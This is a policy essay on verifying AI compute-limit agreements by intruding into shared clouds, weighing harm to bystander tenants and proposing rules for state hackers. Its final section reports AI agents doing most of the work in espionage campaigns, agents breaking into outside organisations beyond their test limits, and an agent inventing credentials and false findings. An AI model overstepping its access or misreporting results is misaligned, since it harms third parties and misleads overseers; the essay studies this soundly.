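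Someone who saw only the rental record wouldn't know the 40 per cent utilisation figure, but could still calculate that 100,000 chips running at full speed could have done at most 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations in that time. A developer that understated its total as 10²⁵ operations would have to explain why it had paid for 100,000 chips and used them at 4 per cent.

Rental records can also show that other customers did not break an agreement, without anyone inspecting their work. Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which a data centre keeps a register of what its chips have done to show that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. Suppose a developer uses 100,000 of a data centre's 150,000 chips for 29 days. The other 50,000 supply about 35 million chip-hours in that time, but a second run of 10²⁶ operations would need 69 million at the same rate of use. The remaining customers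 could not have finished one that month even by pooling all their chips, but they could have in two months, so the data centre has to keep its register going after the first month.

This works much less well when the limit is low. At the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations, 35 million chip-hours are enough for 50 runs, and a customer with 1,000 chips could complete one in 29 days. The verifier would have to check every customer of that size, and also smaller ones that might be working together, since Scher and Thiergart expect a cheat to spread a forbidden run over several modest sites. Baker and colleagues confine their proposals to projects that use thousands of chips for several months, partly to leave smaller users alone. An agreement with a lower limit could therefore expose more bystanders to checking.

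The rental record is least informative about what kind of work the chips are doing. Like a satellite image, it may not show whether they are training a model or running one. It might show how the chips were connected, which helps a little, because a group of chips can answer questions in text over links too slow for training a model together. To do better than an informed guess, the verifier would probably need the developer's code or logs.

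### Four places to look

Cloud providers group their data centres into *regions*. In a hypothetical example, one region has 150,000 AI chips and 10,000 tenants from 50 countries. Five hundred of the tenants rent AI chips, including the developer under suspicion, which rents 100,000. The developer sells access to its models to 2,000 businesses. The provider has 20 regions worldwide, with a total of 200,000 tenants from 120 countries.

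The developer's own systems would reveal the most. They hold its training code, plans and test results, and may also show what the developer is doing in other companies' clouds. Anthropic, for example, has built software that spreads its work over chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*. An intruder in these systems would expose none of the other 9,999 tenants, but would expose the developer's staff, as well as the 2,000 businesses if the same systems recorded what they had asked the models. The intruder might also be able to copy the model.

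The developer's tenant account is the part of the provider's cloud that the developer manages. It would show which chips the developer had rented and when, and it might also hold the training data and the weights. Again, no other tenant would be exposed, though the 2,000 businesses might be. A verifier could miss chips that a cheating developer rented through a second company, because the first account would contain no trace of them.

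That second company would appear in the provider's allocation and billing records, as would the other 9,999 tenants and everything needed to work out the leftover chip-hours. An intruder could see what each tenant rented, when, and at what price, but could not read their files. If the provider kept separate records for AI chips, only 499 other tenants would be exposed. Most tenants, such as a furniture shop, would lose very little if a foreign government learned their hosting bill, but a defence ministry or a rival AI developer might care a great deal.

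The control plane makes the allocations, so an intruder there could learn everything in the records and could also access or stop much of what runs in the region. The contents of all 9,999 other tenants' systems would be exposed. If each tenant held details of 1,000 people, the breach would expose about ten million people. If the provider used one identity system for all its regions, the intruder could reach 199,999 other tenants in 120 countries, much as the signing key stolen from Microsoft could open mailboxes around the world.

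| Place | What it reveals about the developer | What it leaves out | Others exposed in the invented region |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own systems | Amount and kind of work, possibly in every cloud it uses | Anything it hides from its own records | Its staff and up to 2,000 business customers |
| Its tenant account | Chips, dates and location in this cloud, perhaps the model itself | Chips rented in another name | Up to 2,000 business customers |
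| Allocation and billing records | Chips, dates and location, and the chip-hours left over | The kind of work | 499 to 9,999 tenants, but not their files |
| The control plane | All of the above for this cloud, unless encryption prevents it | Work in other clouds | 9,999 tenants with their files, or 199,999 if regions share an identity system |

A verifier who cared about bystanders would choose the billing records, because they show how much computing was used across the whole region and contain few secrets. If states ever tolerated intrusion into a commercial cloud, reading these records would be the easiest kind to justify.

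A provider that found the intruder in its billing records would have to treat all 9,999 tenants' files as at risk until it had ruled out a breach of the control plane, and many tenants would pay for security checks. A verifier who found 100,000 chips in heavy use would also want to know what they were doing. The billing records would not show this, so the verifier would be tempted to move on to a part of the cloud that exposed more about the tenants.

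### Who shares these clouds

Anthropic rents computing power from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX. Its SpaceX agreements, worth up to $120.5 billion, are with a subsidiary formerly called X.AI, according to IBTimes UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres*. That subsidiary develops its own AI models, so an intruder checking on Anthropic there might also expose a competitor.

Anthropic has signed dozens of contracts, some with start-ups and former cryptocurrency miners. The Indian Express' *Anthropic is racing to obtain the AI boom’s most vital resource* adds that Anthropic and OpenAI have to rely on others for computing power, while Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta have the money to buy their own chips. To calculate Anthropic's total computing power from the providers' records, a verifier would have to break into the systems of at least four companies, and each break-in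 would expose more bystanders.

A Microsoft outage on 12 November 2026 gave some idea of who those bystanders are. The company's email and office services, which had over 450 million paid subscriptions, failed in many countries. British police forces could not receive online crime reports, pharmacists warned of delays to prescriptions, and a European bond repurchase came to a halt, according to Financial Express' *Microsoft, AWS, Google Cloud*. Arab News' *The Microsoft global outage* reports that a school in Saudi Arabia sent out exam materials over WhatsApp and a company in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) struggled to get bulk sales approved. Microsoft traced the failure to a fault from an earlier network upgrade and said hacking was not involved.

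These customers use Microsoft's office software, but their data isn't necessarily on machines next to AI chips. An intruder looking for AI training would put them at risk only if Microsoft's office software and AI businesses shared something, such as a network, a sign-in system or administrators. The outage shows that one mistake in a shared part can affect police forces, schools and traders on several continents at once, but it doesn't show how much Microsoft's AI business shares with its email service.

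Governments use the same clouds. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle hold a joint contract to supply the US military, and the first three also supply Anthropic. Amazon's AWS has more than 900 data centres in over 50 countries and serves millions of companies and governments, according to Moffet and Travers's *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*. In Bahrain, more than 85 per cent of the government's computing runs in the cloud, according to AWS's own *Bahrain’s cloud-first success story*. When cloud services failed around the world in October 2025, the country's digital agency reported problems with a few government systems (iGA, 2025).

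If the United States and China were checking on each other, several of the states hosting the chips would be uninvolved. The UAE is building a large AI campus, and OpenAI and Oracle are due to operate its first phase, according to EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026). But nobody had signed a lease by September, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers*, so OpenAI's role is less settled than this suggests. Microsoft planned to open a cloud region in Saudi Arabia in November. A developer also announced a $2.3 billion AI data centre in Indonesia, according to Lee (2025), *Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence*.

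A host country may not know whose data it has. According to Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, an Israeli military intelligence unit reportedly stored recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft servers in the Netherlands until Microsoft cut off the unit's access in October 2025. An intelligence service that wanted to know what Israel was doing with AI might have broken into those servers. The break-in would have taken place in an uninvolved state, and it would have again exposed the Palestinians, third parties whom Israel had already spied on.

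The intruder also couldn't count the bystanders beforehand. Cloud providers don't publish lists of their customers or say where each one's work is, and the work can move between regions, as *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, points out. It adds that most governments don't know in detail which of their own essential services depend on which cloud. A state could therefore promise to weigh the harm to third parties before it broke in, but neither it nor the third parties' governments could measure that harm.

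### Sites with a single tenant

The strongest objection to the invented region, which puts a giant training run among thousands of ordinary customers, is that developers often train large models at their own sites. According to Lee, new US training centres are going up in remote parts of Indiana, Iowa and Wyoming, close to power plants, while centres that run finished models can be nearer to cities and users. Anthropic has begun leasing capacity under a plan called Anthropic Direct, in which outside partners supply the property and power and operate the data centres.

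If the developer in the example had its 100,000 chips in a separate building, with separate records and administrators, an intruder could in principle count them without exposing any of the other 9,999 tenants. The only bystanders might be the operator, its staff, and any of the developer's customers whose data was there.

A separate building doesn't guarantee separate systems, though. Large data centres use management software to track their equipment, power and cooling, and an operator with ten sites may well use the same software and the same staff for all of them. A site owned by a big cloud company may use the company's ordinary sign-in system. An outsider would rarely know, because companies have good reasons not to publish such details.

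Providers can also separate the systems. AWS opened a European Sovereign Cloud in Germany in January 2026, physically and logically separate from its other regions and run by staff in the EU. ETN's *AWS todisti*, an article on a Finnish electronics news site, says that AWS disconnected it from the company's global network for several hours on 24 October and reported that customers' applications kept working. AWS ran the test itself, and it tested whether the region could operate independently, not whether it could resist intruders. The region is normally connected to the global network. But if a region can run without the rest of the company's systems, a provider has some choice about whether an intruder in one region can reach 9,999 other tenants or 199,999.

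Separate training sites also help less if an agreement covers the use of models as well as their training. Baker and colleagues give the example of a rule that a powerful model must pass safety tests before its developer releases it widely. To check that, a verifier would want to know which model was answering the public's questions. Developers often run their models on rented servers in several clouds, so the check would lead back to infrastructure that ordinary customers also use.

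The hardest problem is that single-tenant sites allow a narrow intrusion mainly where the developer already admits to training AI. A developer that meant to break an agreement might prefer to rent a few thousand chips from each of several commercial clouds under other names.

### What confidential computing would hide

Encryption can protect data in storage or in a cable, but a computer normally has to decrypt data before it can work on it. With *confidential computing*, the chip decrypts the data inside a protected area that the rest of the machine, including the provider's own software, can't read. The chip can also sign a statement of what program is running inside, so the customer can check it remotely.

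If all 9,999 bystanders in the invented region used confidential computing for all their work, and it worked as intended, an intruder in the control plane would find it much harder to read their data. The intruder could still see who the tenants were, how many machines each one rented, and when. It could also switch the machines off or delete them, because confidential computing does nothing to keep a service running.

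Confidential computing would help some common services less. An email service that runs in a protected area still has to show messages to anyone who signs in, so this protection would not have stopped the intruders who used Microsoft's stolen signing key.

It may also fail against the intruders who matter here. Scher and Thiergart warned in 2024 that existing AI chips might not be secure enough against well-resourced states. Baker and colleagues list further unsolved problems, such as how to confirm that a chip matches its published design when one side doesn't trust the manufacturer. They also think states relying on these features might need to replace the less secure chips already in use.

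AWS makes stronger claims about its own protections. It told ETN that it had designed its virtual servers to keep even AWS out of customers' content, and that it can't read data encrypted with keys the customer controls. If the company is right about its own product, a customer that sets up and manages its own keys properly has some protection from an intruder inside AWS.

The technology hides almost nothing in a rental record, so a state could still count a developer's chips without being able to read other tenants' files. But it would also hide the developer's code and data, which are the best evidence of what the chips were doing. If every tenant used it, intrusion would do less harm to bystanders, but the verifier would also learn less about whether the rival was cheating.

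### What bystanders lost in the Gulf

On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones hit two AWS data centres in the UAE, and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. These were armed attacks, not computer intrusions, and Iran was not checking compliance with any agreement. According to Just Security, Iran's bombardment began an international armed conflict with both countries, so the law of war applies. The attacks are relevant here only because they show what happens to the customers of a shared site when it stops working.

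In the UAE, people lost access to banking and food-delivery apps. The National's *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain, disrupting services* (2026) reports that government bodies also relied on the affected services. On 24 March, after further drone attacks, journalists in Bahrain could not open the government's portal for online procedures, according to Channels TV's *Amazon's cloud arm says Bahrain service disrupted after drone attacks* (2026).

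AWS divides each region into *availability zones*, separate groups of data centres, so that customers can keep working if one zone fails. In Bahrain the company lost one zone in March and a second in April, which was more than its design could withstand. After the first loss it advised customers to move, and most had done so by the time the whole region went offline, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon AWS unable to restore access to Bahrain* (2026).

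On 15 September AWS announced that it could not recover data held only in Bahrain or only in one of the three UAE zones, as Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026) reports. More than six months after the first strikes, AWS was still trying to recover what it could from the other two UAE zones. Neither article says whose data was lost or how much.

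Nobody has shown that the customers had anything to do with the war. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), found no public information on whether the three data centres were contributing to military operations. RUSI thinks it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether the United States or Israel used the data centres for military work.

An ordinary check on an AI agreement is unlikely to cause losses like these, because an intruder who only reads files doesn't destroy machines as a fire does. A fire is more comparable to sabotage by an intruder who has taken over a control plane, or to a provider shutting down its systems to get an intruder out. A shutdown would probably last days rather than months, since the machines would still exist.

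Sabotage through a control plane could be harder to recover from than a drone strike, though. Most of the Gulf customers recovered in other regions, either by restoring backups or by copying data they could still reach. An intruder who controlled all of a provider's regions might be able to delete the data and any backups kept with that provider, and disrupt the regions that customers would move to.

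The same difference affects plans to protect AI data centres. According to EnterpriseAM, the UAE is considering spreading its planned five-gigawatt campus over sites around the country, so that an attack on any one would do less damage. This is sensible against drones and missiles, but it would do little against an intruder if the same management systems ran every site.

Iranian state television said the purpose of the March attacks was "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting the enemy's military and intelligence work. Just Security could not see how bombing a building would reveal this, and noted that an attacker must establish that a site is a military objective before striking it. But Iran's stated aim resembles that of a verifier, who also wants to know what a foreign cloud is doing and for whom.

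Breaking into the cloud's records would have been a far less destructive way to find out whether an army was using the data centre for its operations, which is an argument for intrusion during a war. But the intruder could still harm the other tenants by acting on the answer. If the records showed that an army was using it, the whole building might become a lawful target. The United States and Israel hold that an attacker weighing the harm need not then count the building's civilian parts separately, while the International Committee of the Red Cross says it must. On the American and Israeli view, a hospital could lose its records in a lawful attack because it unknowingly shared the building with an army.

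## Rules that could limit harm to third parties

A hospital that uses a shared cloud can't choose who else is on it and usually can't find out, so any limit on the harm has to come from the states that break in. Researchers and governments have proposed several limits with ordinary spying or sabotage in mind, and these need some adapting before they can apply to verifying an AI agreement.

### Six norms for state hackers

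Adams, Aitel and colleagues (2021), in *Responsible Cyber Offense*, start from the assumption that states will go on breaking into each other's networks. They think a ban on all attacks through software suppliers would fail, because it would be technically vague and rivals would have no reason to believe that the United States would keep to it. They would rather see states agree on how to break in, and they propose six norms:

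- Test tools on simulated networks before using them, so that they don't crash systems or delete data by accident.
- Avoid indiscriminate targeting.
- Treat forbidden targets as forbidden throughout an operation. Russian hackers have used medical devices as stepping stones into a network when something less dangerous would have done.
- Constrain automation, so that self-spreading code has boundaries and its operator can stop it.
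- Keep criminals and other outsiders from using backdoors.
- Supervise the hackers through political approval, quality control and logs of what they did.

Adams and colleagues call SolarWinds "somewhat responsible" and Exchange irresponsible, which is close to Alperovitch and Ward's verdict. Infosecurity Magazine's *Responsible Cyber Operations* instead lists SolarWinds with NotPetya among the attacks that a responsible state would not carry out, because its effects were so widespread. The six norms allow for either judgment because they deal mainly with what intruders do once they have access. None of them limits how many people an intruder may expose in getting that access, so an intruder could hold a key to every mailbox in the world and still comply with all six.

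DGAP, a German foreign-policy institute, doubts that states would or could follow the norms. A simulated network can't show how real defenders will react, and Russia and Iran have used neighbouring countries as testing grounds. Stuxnet infected more than 100,000 computers even though, as DGAP notes, it was attributed to two of the most capable states. The NSA allegedly put a design flaw into the products of Juniper Networks, an American maker of network equipment, to spy on Juniper's overseas customers. Hackers affiliated with the Chinese authorities later found and used the flaw.

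The Juniper case is a particular problem for the norm on backdoors. Adams and colleagues would accept deliberate flaws as long as the intruder hides them well, but the intruder is a poor judge of how well they are hidden, and a mistake harms the customers.

### What governments have said

In February 2021 Neuberger told reporters that a compromise with the "scope and scale" of SolarWinds was more than a single incident of espionage, partly because it could become disruptive. The Treasury used the same phrase in April and added other complaints, including the theft of FireEye's testing tools, which others could use in attacks if the tools became public. Canada was also concerned that people might lose confidence in software updates.

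Eichensehr, writing in Just Security when the sanctions came out, described this as a cluster of factors without a clear line. The government had not explained which factors were necessary or how much each one counted. A state planning an intrusion couldn't tell from the standard whether exposing 1,800 customers would be acceptable when exposing 18,000 was not. Eichensehr thought some vagueness was unavoidable, since no single feature separated SolarWinds from earlier campaigns. For third parties, the standard has an advantage over the six norms because it counts everyone exposed, including those the intruder never exploited.

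Britain made a more general promise in 2023, when its National Cyber Force, which carries out offensive operations, committed to being accountable, precise and calibrated. Lawfare explains that this means obeying domestic and international law, timing and targeting operations precisely, and carefully assessing their intended impact. The UK government contrasted this with its adversaries' "reckless and indiscriminate" conduct, and The Record reports that the force gave the NotPetya and Exchange attacks as examples.

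These principles apply to operations that alter or disrupt systems. They may not cover an operation that only reads files, as GCHQ's did at Belgacom and as a check on an AI agreement might. Assessing the *intended* impact also does little to protect bystanders, because the intruder does not intend to affect them.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether Britain keeps its promise. MacColl, De Angelis and colleagues (2026) report in *New Thinking on UK Cyber Effects*, a collection that the National Cyber Force paid for, that there is almost no primary evidence about British operations. One contributor, an official in the force, suggests that Britain reconsider some of its principles for the 2030s. RUSI's *Licence to Operate* argues for more openness and for reciprocal agreements that restrict particular techniques, as the 1997 treaty banned anti-personnel mines. That comparison works best for techniques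 that leave behind something others can find, such as a web shell.

The draft AI treaty from Scher and colleagues protects bystanders more explicitly. Under Article XII, parties must minimise collateral harm, including to civilians and essential services, "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements". This duty applies to what the draft calls Protective Actions, such as sabotaging an AI project or seizing its chips, but not to checking for violations under Article X. The exception for mission requirements could also let a state argue that it had to break into a shared provider because that was the easiest way to reach its target.

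Article XII also requires the acting state to publish a statement, as soon as security permits, that identifies what it targeted and when it will stop. This would at least alert a provider's customers. The article also has the Executive Council review whether the action was necessary, proportionate and properly targeted. But parties agree not to retaliate against measured Protective Actions, so a party that hosted the cloud would give up part of its ability to object.

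Existing law may not prevent harm to third parties. In the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data*, the lawyers Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen argue that the United States could sabotage the data China uses for AI without breaking international law, if its tools were precise enough. They discuss the effects on China, but not on anyone else whose data is on the same machines.

### Seven rules and four campaigns

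These proposals and the ways past campaigns exposed bystanders suggest seven rules specific enough to test. The table applies them to the SolarWinds and Exchange campaigns, the 2023 intrusion into Microsoft's cloud, and Salt Typhoon. None of the four was an attempt to verify an agreement, so for the rule on keeping only compliance facts, the table shows whether the intruders limited themselves to a narrow set of information.

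| Rule | SolarWinds | Exchange | Microsoft, 2023 | Salt Typhoon | Whom it would have spared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose targets before entry | Broken | Broken from late February 2021 | Apparently kept | Broken for call records | Most Orion and Exchange bystanders, and most people in the call records |
| Leave no opening others can use | Mostly kept | Broken | No known breach | Unclear | Exchange owners who patched but still had web shells |
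| Do not tamper with updates | Broken | Kept | Kept | No known breach | Nearly all of the 18,000 Orion customers |
| Stay out of control planes | Unclear | Kept | Broken in effect | Broken, if carriers' core systems count | Exchange Online customers and the carriers' subscribers |
| Keep only compliance facts | Broken | Not known | Broken | Broken | People who wrote to the targets or appeared in their records |
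| Close and disclose the opening afterwards | Closed for most, disclosed to nobody | Broken | Broken | Broken | Customers who had to search for the intruder themselves |
| Notify and compensate | Broken | Broken | Broken | Broken | Nobody from the intrusion, but many from its cost |

The Microsoft intruders apparently chose their targets carefully, but they could have opened practically any Exchange Online mailbox. A rule about choosing targets would not have reduced that exposure. The rules on updates and control planes address it by forbidding the kinds of access that reach every customer at once, whatever the intruder's motives.

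Some entries in the control-plane row are debatable. The Microsoft intruders may not have been inside the company's identity system in 2023, but forging its signature gave them the same authority. For SolarWinds, the Atlantic Council's *Broken Trust Report Summary* (2021) finds that the intruders often seem to have been mainly interested in Microsoft's cloud office software, and that SolarWinds was only one of their routes to it. A useful rule would have to distinguish entering a customer's cloud account from controlling the cloud, because the first is much less dangerous to other tenants.

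A state checking an agreement would find it hard to close the opening it used to get in, because it would want to inspect again later. Disclosing a flaw can also endanger the people it is meant to protect. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) describes an operation that could turn a newly released patch into a working attack without human help. The intruder should therefore tell the provider or software maker privately first, so that a fix is ready when the flaw becomes public.

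Compensation would change the intruder's costs. In the comparison of one entry with many, the provider was the cheaper route to *k* targets when *P* + *ks* < *kc*. If the intruder also owed *h* to each of the *N* customers it exposed, the condition would become

*P* + *ks* + *Nh* < *kc*.

If each customer's checks cost $10,000, an invented figure, the extra term for SolarWinds comes to about $1.65 million for each organisation exploited. Breaking in through the provider would then be cheaper only if breaking into each target separately cost at least that much more per target. The costs to bystanders would then affect the intruder's decision, but only if the intruder expected to be caught and made to pay.

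### Who would judge a secret operation?

A state that breaks in secretly is also the only judge of whether it followed the rules. It can tell itself that the mission left no alternative, and the people it exposed can't challenge that decision because they don't know about it.

Adams and colleagues reply that investigators can often document careless conduct afterwards. The public learned about the weak passwords on the Exchange web shells this way. After SolarWinds, American agencies published a detailed analysis of 18 files linked to the intrusion, according to Morrison Foerster. Adams and colleagues would judge an intelligence service on its record over many operations, since one mistake doesn't prove it is reckless.

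Investigators can do this only if someone notices the intrusion and reports it. Skingsley points out that FireEye had no legal duty to tell the US government what it had found in 2020, but did so voluntarily. The evidence may also be scattered. When intruders used ConnectWise's credentials in October 2026, the company could not see into its customers' tenants, so it could not tell which ones the intruders had entered, according to iTnews' *Stolen ConnectWise 'SkyKick' credential exposed Microsoft 365 tenants*.

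DGAP concludes that outsiders can hardly ever tell whether an operation was responsible, because a selective intruder may only want to stay hidden. This matters less for a rule about conduct, since an intruder can follow such a rule for any reason.

The objection is strongest against the rule that intruders keep only facts about compliance. Investigators may be able to work out what an intruder copied, but they can't see what the intruder's government later deleted, kept or gave to another agency. Inspectors under the draft treaty would have a similar duty to pass on only what was relevant to the agreement, but the inspected state would at least approve them beforehand and know when they were there. Tampered updates and leftover backdoors are much easier to prove, so rules against them depend less on trusting the intruder.

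### A hiding place for cheats

If states promised not to break into shared cloud providers, a state planning to cheat might put its forbidden training run inside one. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find a separate data centre with as few as about 10,000 H100-equivalent chips. A cheating state would therefore have good reason to rent chips alongside thousands of ordinary customers instead.

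A promise not to break into clouds would still allow inspectors to monitor them. Under the draft treaty, a commercial cloud with more than 16 H100-equivalent chips would come under continuous on-site verification, though it could stay privately owned. Inspectors could have some of the declared work rerun to check the declarations. The monitoring would also cover customers who used the chips remotely from countries outside the agreement. A cheat who moved into such a cloud would therefore be in one of the places that inspectors watched most closely.

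The draft treaty also calls for parties to avoid keeping AI chips alongside other computing equipment, because mixing them might make verification harder. Separation could protect third parties too, since a hospital's records would be less likely to share systems with a training run. Scher and colleagues don't insist on separation, because AI chips often sit alongside other chips today and separating them might cause more inconvenience than monitoring a mixed data centre.

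The objection is stronger if an agreement has no inspections, or if the cheat rents chips in a country that has not joined and won't help. A rule against entering shared providers would then leave states unable to detect some cheating. States could make an exception for emergencies, but each would be tempted to treat its own suspicions as emergencies. They could instead agree that a party must open a provider's rental records to inspectors when another party presents credible evidence, and treat a refusal as a breach. This would help states detect more cheating without exposing the other tenants, although it wouldn't help in a country outside the agreement.

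### AI agents and the limits of restraint

*AI agents*, programs that pursue a goal through many steps with little supervision, can do much of the manual work that once forced intruders to be selective. In September 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group used an AI agent against roughly thirty organisations and broke into a few of them, according to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). People chose the targets, but the agent did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. Anthropic, whose product the group misused, estimated that people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign.

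Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) reports a larger campaign a year later, in which another espionage group used agents against more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries in 11 days, or about 18 a day. CrowdStrike confirmed further activity inside nine of those organisations. A person still picked the targets, but CrowdStrike found that the group's target list had grown since it began using AI.

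In the ConnectWise case, the security company Huntress found almost 1,000 tenants with sign-in activity from the intruders' address, and the sign-ins succeeded in more than 300, according to Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack*. If these are among the 2,250 tenants that Microsoft counted, the intruders got into at least 13 per cent of those they tried. The SolarWinds intruders exploited under 1 per cent of the recipients, but that figure counts thefts, and a successful sign-in may involve much less. The ConnectWise intruders went through the tenants in sorted order, a few seconds apart, which suggests a script was working through a list. Someone may have chosen the names on that list, but nobody seems to have considered each tenant as the script reached it.

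Automation can therefore weaken restraint even when people still choose the targets. Adams and colleagues wrote their norm on automation with self-spreading code in mind, and it doesn't fully cover agents that choose their own routes. An agent that finds one route blocked may try another, which may pass through a bystander's system that its operator never considered. Instructions that only name the targets don't specify which bystanders the agent may expose in reaching them.

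Agents have also gone outside their limits with no government involved. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that AI agents had broken into outside organisations during tests, though neither company had meant its agents to leave the test. An intelligence agency could make the same kind of mistake with an agent it had sincerely told to stay within one customer's account.

Automation could also help operators limit harm, if they wanted to. They could give an agent access to a fixed list of systems, block everything else with controls the agent can't change, and keep a complete log. Such records may also help investigators. CrowdStrike recovered transcripts showing the operator's instructions to the agents, which are much better evidence of intent than a list of victims. Google's analysts say current AI attack tools "trade stealth for velocity" and leave traces that make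 them easier to catch, but they expect later tools to be stealthier.

A verifier would also have reason to be cautious because AI agents can report false results. Anthropic found that the agent in the 2025 campaign sometimes invented credentials or claimed to have obtained secrets that were already public. Such reports waste some of a spy's time, but they might lead a government checking an AI agreement to accuse its rival of a violation that never happened.
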